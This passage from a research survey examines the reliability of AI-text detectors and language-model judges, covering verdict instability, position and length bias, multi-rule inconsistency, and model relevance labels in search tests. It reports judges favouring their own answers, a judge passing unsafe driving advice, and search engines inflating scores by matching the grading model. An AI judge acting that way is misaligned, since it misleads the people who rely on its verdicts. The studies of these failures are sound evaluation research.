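Ozaman found the same problem in the Kazakh data. The human passages were excerpts from published pages, while the machine-written ones were complete compositions. A digit appeared in 86% of the human passages and 28% of the machine-written ones. A simple formula based on 23 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, ranked the two groups almost perfectly. Ozaman therefore treats the trained classifiers' near-perfect ranking as an upper limit on their performance on real submissions.

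Dates are an obvious clue when all the human texts are old, so Desai and colleagues tested their effect by changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. Carbon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on either prose or ideas, no more than when given the same prompt again. Dates can still mislead a model, though. Opus 5.5 was right about 80% of the time on texts whose prose a model had written from a person's ideas, but only 35.4% of the time on those where it cited an early date as evidence of human writing.

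### Naming the lab or the person

Even when a detector correctly labels a text as human-written, someone other than the supposed author may have written it. Desai and colleagues therefore also asked models to name the author. The test included stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other companies, the best model named the right company 35% of the time. The strongest models mistook nearly all texts from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude's, which fits reports that some developers train their models on Claude's output.

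Desai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise people from their writing, using 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. The model had also rated how familiar each reviewer was, given only their name. It correctly identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it had rated as very familiar, and for none by people it had rated as unknown. An archive could therefore use this ability to question a byline only if the writer is famous.

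Imitation can lead the method to name the wrong author. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. For 74 of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it named the imitated user at least once. Because the prompt is to name a human author, a model following it may name the person imitated even if it would have called the text machine-written when asked whether a machine wrote it.

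### Where the low error rates apply

The best results cover English texts of a few hundred words or more that are wholly human or wholly machine-written. The documents in Desai and colleagues' study averaged 751 words, and the admissions essays ran from about 250 to 500 words. The results hold for Pangram, for GPTZero's strictest label (on false accusations only) and for the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Not every model given the same prompt does as well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model, flagged about 208 of the 9,687 English human texts as machine-written, while Carbon flagged one.

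There is much less evidence for other languages. Desai and colleagues included web pages in 24 languages but left all non-English text out of their count of false accusations, and Ozaman did not test the strongest general-purpose models on Kazakh. Short posts and comments are another gap, as the results on 50-word excerpts suggest. Ozaman advises anyone who runs a detector on such material to set its threshold using local human writing of the same genre and length, to publish the resulting false-positive rate with its margin of error, and to treat a flag as a reason to talk to the writer, never as proof.

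## Experiments that change one feature and watch the verdict

Researchers can catch some of a model judge's errors without knowing the correct verdicts. They change something that has no bearing on an answer's quality, such as whether it comes first or second, and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The method needs no human labels, so it is inexpensive and avoids the labelling mistakes that complicate tests of fact-checkers.

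The number of changed verdicts gives a minimum error rate. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers twice and picks a different winner for 20 of them. At least one verdict on each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the judge's 200 verdicts, or 10%, are errors. The real rate may be much higher, because a mistake the judge makes both times goes unnoticed.

### Running the same judge again

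Language models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models as judges, three times each with the same instructions. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary contradicted its source. One source article describes a white humpback whale swimming off Australia, but its summary describes the whale being captured off the Western Isles. In another task, the judges chose the better of two chatbots' conversations from MT-Bench or declared a tie.

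The table shows each judge's consistency with itself as Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity on the summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, summaries | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Alpha, MT-Bench | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
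| Accuracy, single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy, majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy, random choice switched off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. A majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that making a judge's verdicts repeatable by switching off its random choice of words lowers its accuracy. Their figures hardly support this, because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

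Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison 50 times, using two small OpenAI models and 29 questions. The paper's *flip rate* is the share of a judge's verdicts on a question that differ from its most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict / number of runs)

The average was 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in a few questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so the rate on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

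Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven comparisons would change if rerun. But a flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. If 10% of a judge's verdicts on a question go against its usual one, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. On the other hand, the order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so some flips come from the order and would not occur in identical runs.

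A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs about 87% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%. That majority is the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong.

Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next word. In Yagubyan's study, this lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that newer judges also vary at this setting. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform to compare ten models' answers with those of a fixed reference model. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One likely cause, which Ayyagari didn't test, is that cloud servers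 process many users' requests together, and the grouping affects how the servers round numbers.

Gemini's flipped verdicts barely affected its overall ranking of the ten models. Its top group contained the same models in all ten runs, whatever the size of the group, and no model went from beating the reference model to losing to it. For the less consistent Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs. Switching judges changed the ranking more, since Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders.

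Averaging over 500 prompts protects a ranking from inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't help an archive that uses a judge to accept or reject documents one at a time. The verdict on a borderline document may depend on when the archive ran the check.

### Order, length and grading scale

The audit by Norman and colleagues showed that position bias varies greatly from judge to judge. Ayyagari's experiment suggests that this bias is separate from random variation, because one judge's flip rate was 2.86% with the answers in one order and 2.89% in the reverse order. Developers therefore need to swap the answers as well as repeat the comparison.

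Yagubyan also reports position bias, with GPT-4o-mini usually preferring answer "A" on 21 of the 29 questions. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. The judge may therefore have favoured its own answers, or found them better.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers by padding 23 answers that contained lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. This made each answer longer and more repetitive, so a good judge should not prefer the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred it in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. The 2026 audit found almost no preference for length in newer judges.

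The wording of the instructions can also affect the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that asked for the same comparison in different words and tried both on ten questions with two judges. The preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

Even the range of scores a prompt asks for can affect the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. Raters could use fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 meant the same as 7 out of 10 or 70 out of 100. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average using intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one rater always scores higher than another.

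| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues recommend a scale of 0 to 5, but its advantage is small and depends on the task. Agreement was best with 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, and with 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are. The students agreed with one another least on the 0 to 10 scale, which may partly explain its low score.

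The study gives stronger evidence that scores on different scales are not interchangeable. When Li and colleagues compared each judge's own scores across the three scales, agreement averaged 0.958 on moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench. For Mistral 7B, the smallest judge, it was 0.479 on MT-Bench. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. Still, a chatbot that scores 8 out of 10 in one study may not be better than one that scores 3.8 out of 5 in another.

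### One rule or fifty-seven

Developers often have a judge check a text against a long list of rules. In one example, a parent asks a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who has trouble sleeping. The chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe and that it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, checked this reply against one rule, which allows information but forbids regulated advice, such as medical advice, and found a violation. When the same rule was in a list of 57, it found no violations.

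Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found this pattern in all six judges they tested. The 57 rules were simplified versions of those that OpenAI publishes for its models, and the judges applied them to 500 conversations. Each judge checked every rule separately and also gave one verdict on the whole list. If breaking any rule means breaking the list, the two methods should satisfy

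verdict on the list = highest verdict on any single rule

where "violated" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. With two rules, the judges broke this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57, they broke it in 40% to 80%.

When Liao and colleagues required a verdict on every rule before the verdict on the list, the two nearly always matched, so the judges were not simply failing to add up their own findings. But between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, got significantly different results inside the list, and the judges found fewer violations of almost all of those rules.

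Some of the increase from two rules to 57 may come from false alarms in the separate checks. If a judge wrongly found a violation in only 2% of single-rule checks, and its errors were independent, it would find at least one violation in 68% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). In those conversations, a correct verdict on the whole list would count as inconsistent with the separate checks.

It is also debatable whether the surrounding rules should make no difference. Liao and colleagues point out that courts read a law as a whole, and that one provision can properly affect the meaning of another. Many of the largest changes concerned style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be creative". A judge given only the creativity rule might mark down a plain, helpful answer, and might be right not to when it is also given the rule on being concise.

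That defence is weaker for rules about safety. On the project's page, Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a "buzzed" person to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS 120B marked this advice as a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but labelled it safe and reported no violation when it checked the full list of rules.

How often such cases occur in everyday use is unknown. About a third of the 500 conversations came from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected chatbot behaviour, so the set probably contains a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary traffic does.

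Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Requiring a verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less so.
- Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to match its own single-rule verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38% of conversations.
- Rewriting the rules, with the priorities between them spelled out, made Gemma's verdicts consistent in 18% to 21% of conversations where they had not been, and inconsistent in another 4%.

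The training taught Gemma to match its earlier verdicts from the single-rule checks, so any false alarms in those checks would have carried over into its new verdicts on the list. To find out whether the trained judge is more accurate, a developer still needs people to label some of the conversations.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

A model that picks its own answer over another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing only answers of about equal quality.

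Twenty models each answered 100 questions. Two models from outside this group, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted a preference only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

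Because some judges rarely make the same choice in both orders, the study needed a baseline for each one. The researchers gave the judge pairs of equal answers by other models, named one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target in both orders. The bias is the difference:

bias = share of pairs where it chose its own answer − share of pairs where it chose the target

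| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Yang and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Seven judges picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, so their bias results are unreliable. Among the other 13, LongCat picked the better answer most often, 87% of the time, but also had the strongest bias towards its own answers.

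The paired answers were only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the study's margin for a tie. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. That agreement is reasonable for cases chosen to be difficult, but some judges may have preferred their own answers because those answers were better.

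Subtracting the baseline can't fully remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The target is as likely to be the shorter answer as the longer one. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer and writes the longest answers of all 20 models. It will choose its own answer every time and the target half the time, so its bias will be +50 points even if its choices don't depend on who wrote each answer. A model that writes short answers but prefers long ones will seem biased against itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which estimates quality from the verdicts of three other models, also found that the style of the answers influences the bias.

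Running other judges on the same pairs would help distinguish between the explanations. If most of them also preferred LongCat's answers, style or quality would be a more likely cause than self-preference. A developer choosing a judge has reason to worry in either case, because answers that resemble the judge's own get an unearned advantage.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy on four of the judges that favoured their own answers. Each judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and its verdict was the answer that won on most of the five. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, though more than half of the improvement came from LongCat. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

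### When a different model changes a research finding

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts and then look for patterns in the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the conclusions of such studies depend on the choice of model and prompt. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task.

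One task was to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues ran 2,361 such comparisons, first with the original labels, most of which people had assigned, and then with each model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if the result was statistically significant with only one set of labels, or if the two results pointed in opposite directions.

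| Labels from | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. GPT-4o was the best of the 18 models.

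GPT-4o produced false differences about three times as often as random labelling. Random mistakes tend to hide differences because they affect both groups alike. To create a false difference, a model has to make different mistakes in the two groups, such as calling a neutral sentence right-wing because it uses a phrase typical of Conservative politicians. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, and in one task a model with an F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

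Some of these errors are trivial. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a comparison counts as wrong if p is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model's. False positives reached almost 70% for comparisons just above the threshold. A second team of human labellers would also have changed whether some of these results were significant, but the study did not include one. Errors were also common far from the threshold, where small disagreements about labels should not matter.

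The same flexibility makes cheating easy. In 94.4% of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. In 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A reader who sees only the published combination has almost no way to tell whether the researchers chose it in advance.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce the risk. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised them to 30–40%. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the usual 5% but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was still about 20%, since even a sample that size misses some real differences.

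They advise researchers to commit to a model and prompt before labelling begins, and to report the results of every combination they try.

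## Replacing human assessors in tests of search engines

Tests of search engines rely on people to read search results and record which ones answer the query. This is slow and expensive, and since 2023 researchers have argued over whether a language model can do it instead. A model will label many documents differently from a person, but the test can still work if it ranks the search engines correctly.

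### How a test collection works

A *test collection* is a fixed set of documents, a list of search needs called topics, and *relevance labels* that record how well each document answers each topic. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how NIST builds one for its yearly TREC tests. Nobody can read millions of documents for every topic, so the organisers pool the highest-ranked results from all the participating systems and have a person label everything in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. A typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

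In the 2024 retrieval test, systems searched 113.5 million web passages for answers to 301 questions from Bing's logs, such as "why disability insurance is a smart investment". A passage got a 0 if it was unrelated to the question, a 1 if it was related but didn't answer it, a 2 if it gave a partial or unclear answer, and a 3 if it was devoted to the question and answered it.

The usual score, nDCG, gives more weight to results near the top of the list. If g₁ is the label of the first result, g₂ that of the second and so on,

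DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Suppose only two passages are relevant, with labels 3 and 2, and a system ranks them first and third. Its DCG is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order would give 4.26, so the nDCG is 0.94. A system's overall score is its average nDCG over all topics.

### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau

In a substitution experiment, researchers score every system with human labels, score them again with a model's labels, and compare the two rankings. They usually report *Kendall's tau*, which Thakur and colleagues also used for citation support:

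tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Five systems form ten pairs. If human labels rank them A, B, C, D, E and the model's labels rank them A, C, B, D, E, the rankings agree on nine pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − tau) / 2.

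Tau treats all swaps alike. Swapping A and B would also give 0.8, although it changes which system wins.

Imperfect labels can probably still produce the right ranking of systems, because many errors average out over the topics. Soboroff recounts a 1998 study in which Ellen Voorhees found that people often disagree about relevance, but this hardly affects the order of the systems.

### The case for model labels

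Since late 2022, Microsoft has used labels from language models alongside labels from human experts for most of its offline tests of Bing. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reported that the models were as accurate as human labellers for evaluating search systems. But its public test used a TREC collection from 2004, whose labels the model could have seen in training, and a version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not use. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the method as an open tool that runs on publicly available models.

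*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) then tested UMBRELA with GPT-4o at TREC 2024, on topics too new for the model to have seen labels for them. The study compared 77 rankings from 19 teams on 27 topics that NIST assessors had also labelled manually.

| Score | Tau, scores averaged over topics | Tau on a single topic, on average |
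|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 results | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG, first 100 results | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of relevant passages in the first 100 results | 0.93 | 0.83 |

With the first of these scores, the two sets of labels put about 6% of pairs in opposite order when the scores are averaged over the topics, but about 22% on a single topic. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that model labels can replace human ones for measuring a system's overall performance. The single-topic figures give much less support for using model labels to find which questions a search engine answers badly.

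The study also tried two mixed methods. In both, people labelled only the passages that GPT-4o had not rejected, and in one they also saw its labels. The resulting rankings matched the fully human ranking no better than GPT-4o's did, so Upadhyay and colleagues saw no obvious benefit in paying for human help. But the comparison puts the mixed methods at a disadvantage, because they covered different topics from the 27 that both GPT-4o and the unaided assessors labelled. Rankings vary between sets of topics regardless of who labels them.

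Later studies also found high correlations between system rankings based on model labels and those based on human labels. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *TRUE*, had Llama 3.3 70B label passages according to a detailed rubric and got a tau of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.85 on three collections. Its kappas with human labels on the four-point scale were only 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20, so the rankings can be similar even when the labels for individual passages often differ. Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, told six models to judge as, for example, an expert in the subject or someone who checks evidence. The larger models ranked the systems in much the same order whichever role they were given, while the smaller models' rankings were less stable.

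### Disagreement about the best systems

A high tau can come mostly from easy comparisons between good and bad systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) re-examined the TREC 2024 data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* and found that tau was 0.89 for all systems but 0.51 for the 20 ranked highest with human labels. About a quarter of the pairs in this group were in opposite order under the two sets of labels. The system ranked first with GPT-4o's labels was fifth with human labels, and the system ranked first with human labels was sixth with GPT-4o's.

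These are the comparisons that matter most to researchers, who usually have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. But the drop doesn't prove that GPT-4o is a worse labeller than a second person would be, because there were only 27 topics and the best systems have such similar scores that even small differences in the labels can reorder them. No second group of assessors labelled the same topics, which would have shown how much of the disagreement is normal between people.

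### A search engine graded by its own model

Soboroff, who also co-wrote the TREC 2024 study, objects in principle to using labels from models. He argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as ranking it. If a model is good enough to produce the labels, developers will also use it in their search engines, and the test will then compare the model with itself.

One TREC topic was how people should dispose of their electronic devices. GPT-4o gave the highest label to a page about recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the NIST assessor considered irrelevant. A search engine that ranks with GPT-4o would put this page near the top. If GPT-4o also supplied the labels, that engine would get full credit for the page, and an engine that ranked it lower, in line with the assessor's judgment, would lose points.

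Soboroff also argues that a model's labels can only measure search engines that are worse than the model. No engine can score higher than one that matches the labels exactly, so an engine that is better than the model loses points wherever it corrects one of the model's mistakes.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Suppose each document is either relevant or irrelevant, and the grading model's answer key labels 90% of them correctly. Engine A labels 98% correctly and engine B 85%, and their errors are independent of the key's. A then matches the key on 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 88% of documents and B on 78%, so A's score is too low but A still ranks above B. The ranking goes wrong with engine C, which uses the grading model itself. C matches the key on every document and ranks above A, although it labels only 90% correctly. The main danger is therefore that an engine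 and the grading model make the same mistakes. A better grading model would make fewer mistakes, but an engine built on it would still get credit for those that remain.

Human labels also set a ceiling, as Soboroff acknowledges, but a search engine can't have the human assessor inside it.

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, considered two reasons why circularity might not matter in practice. The grading model might be too expensive to run inside a search engine, or it might have information the engine lacks. They noted that the first reason fails if an engine uses the model only to reorder a few top results.

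Clarke's team showed at TREC 2024 that this was already practical. They pooled the results of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o judge the passages, and submitted them ranked by its judgments. This entry came 5th when scored with GPT-4o's labels and 28th with human labels. A second entry used a model to reorder the results of the organisers' baseline system, which raised the baseline from 9th to 4th place with human labels. Ranking with a model can therefore also improve a search engine for its users, so honest developers have a reason to do it.

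Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results using the same labels that UMBRELA later used for grading.

| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the best five, tau was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reordering made the leading systems more alike, leaving little real difference to detect. The inflated scores of twelve systems are stronger evidence, with nDCG above 0.95 using the model's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 using human ones. The simulation is an extreme case, since real developers would not have the exact labels, but they could come close by using the same model and a similar prompt.

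### Labels that are too generous

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label the relevance of passages from two TREC collections. On a four-point scale, the models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher label than people had, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. When the models chose only between relevant and irrelevant, they gave 19% to 45% a higher label than people had.

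GPT-4o also overrated passages, though less so. For an average topic at TREC 2024, it labelled 67% of the pooled passages as at least related to the question, while NIST assessors labelled 48% that way. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024), 82% to 98% of the "not relevant" labels from the five strongest of nine models matched the human label, compared with only 39% to 69% of the "relevant" ones. The results also depended on the prompt. With the simplest one, GPT-4o labelled 32% of passages relevant, almost the same as the human figure of 33%.

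Models differ in the mistakes they make. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested three models on Wikipedia articles that people had labelled for relevance for an older series of search tests. Llama 3.1 8B accepted over 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4o-mini rejected over 80% of those irrelevant articles but missed 36% to 43% of the relevant ones.

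If a model overrated every search engine's results equally, the ranking of the engines would not change, but some of these errors depend on the wording of the text. Alaofi and colleagues found that many models labelled irrelevant passages as relevant when the researchers added words from the query. A model with this weakness could unfairly favour search engines that match words rather than meaning.

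A model may also label a document correctly on the basis of the wrong passage. The people who labelled the Wikipedia articles had highlighted every relevant passage, so Saha and colleagues asked models to do the same for articles known to be relevant. In one set-up, GPT-4.1-mini selected 72% of the text that people had highlighted, but 38% of its selection was text they had not highlighted. In one of the two collections, Llama marked more than half of the article in about 81% of cases, so it could easily include the relevant passage without identifying it as relevant.

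This is only indirect evidence about the models' reasons. The researchers asked for labels and highlights in separate prompts, so a model could have labelled an article for one reason and highlighted passages in it for another. People might also disagree about where a relevant passage begins and ends, and the study reports no second set of human highlights for comparison.

### Why some retrievers favour machine-written text

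Modern search engines often use *neural retrievers*, which turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank documents by how closely their numbers match the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Researchers call this *source bias*. Because of it, a website could rank higher by having a model rewrite its pages, even if the new version added no information.

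Two studies from 2026 show that the finding holds for some retrievers but not for neural retrievers in general. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, first reproduced the original result with four retrievers, all trained on MS MARCO, a large set of queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They then compared the retriever Contriever before and after this training. Each document had an original version and a rewrite by Llama 2, and the table shows how often each version of the right document came first.

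| Collection | Training on MS MARCO | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Before | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| SciFact | After | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Natural Questions | Before | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Natural Questions | After | 25.9% | 32.5% |

The training reversed Contriever's preference between human and machine text on both collections. The result on Natural Questions, which has 7,830 test queries, is more reliable than the result on SciFact, which has only 300. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text on one collection and machine text on the other.

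Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, and the preference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. Eight other retrievers gave mixed results. The machine-written passages were often shorter, but making them longer didn't remove the preference.

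Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for machine-written text to the training examples. Passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable than the rest of the collection, and their words slightly more specific. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate these features with relevance will therefore favour machine-written text, even though its training labels don't record who wrote the passages.

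Predictability alone explains very little. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and the retrievers' scores was only −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity, measured with the retriever's own internal representation, matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues think the retrievers respond to a wider set of surface features that perplexity only partly captures.

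They reduced the preference in two ways. One was to choose irrelevant training passages whose surface features resembled those of the relevant ones. The other was to remove, when the search engine runs, the part of a document's numerical representation that reflects these features.

This preference was learned from human labels, so human labelling doesn't by itself protect a search engine against it. Both studies used machine rewrites of human passages, which isolates the effect of style but doesn't show how often machine-written pages outrank better human ones on the open web.

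### Keeping some human labels

Few critics want to exclude models from assessment altogether. Soboroff suggests that a model could look for mistakes in a person's labels, though people may trust its corrections too readily. Soboroff also accepts a model as a labeller if it has information that the search engines lack, for example from training on human labels for the same topics.

Models and human assessors can also divide the labelling. In the filtering method at TREC 2024, GPT-4o removed the passages it labelled completely irrelevant, which cut the assessors' pool by about 40%. Models get this label right more often than any other. The filter can still remove relevant passages, and the assessors can't find these errors because nobody reads the rejected passages.

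Takehi and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, instead send people the passages on which the model is least certain. According to Saha and colleagues, the method first uses a small set of human labels to measure how far the model's scores can be trusted. This step is essential because a model's stated probabilities can fail to indicate whether its labels are correct. In the study by Yu and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B's average probability was 0.977 when it correctly labelled a passage relevant and 0.976 when it did so wrongly. If right and wrong labels have the same score, adjusting the score cannot separate them, and the method will not send the mistakes to a person.

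*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) uses a small sample of human labels to measure a language model's error and put a margin of uncertainty around a search engine's score. The model labels the results for every query, and people label them for a few. Suppose the model's labels give an engine an average score of 0.80 over 1,000 queries. On 50 of these, chosen at random, the model's labels give 0.79 and human labels give 0.68. Subtracting the difference of 0.11 from 0.80 gives a corrected score of about 0.69. The margin around it depends on how much the model's error varies between queries and how many queries people labelled.

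The correction also helps counter circularity if researchers calculate it separately for each engine. An engine that copies the grading model's mistakes will have a large gap between its two scores on the human sample, so the correction will remove most of its unearned advantage. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, this would lower the scores above 0.95 to around 0.70. Identifying the best of those twelve systems would be much harder, because their human scores were within 0.04 of one another and the margin of error from a sample of 50 queries might well be larger.

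## Correcting for an evaluator's errors, and the limits of correction

Even if a judge makes many mistakes, developers can estimate a chatbot's true score from the judge's verdicts, as long as they know how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction works only for totals, so it can show that about 60% of a chatbot's answers are right, but not which ones.

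### How errors distort a score

Let θ be the share of a chatbot's answers that are truly correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, with "correct" as the positive verdict. The judge marks a share q₁ of the correct answers as correct, but also a share 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones. The score it gives the chatbot is therefore, on average,

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

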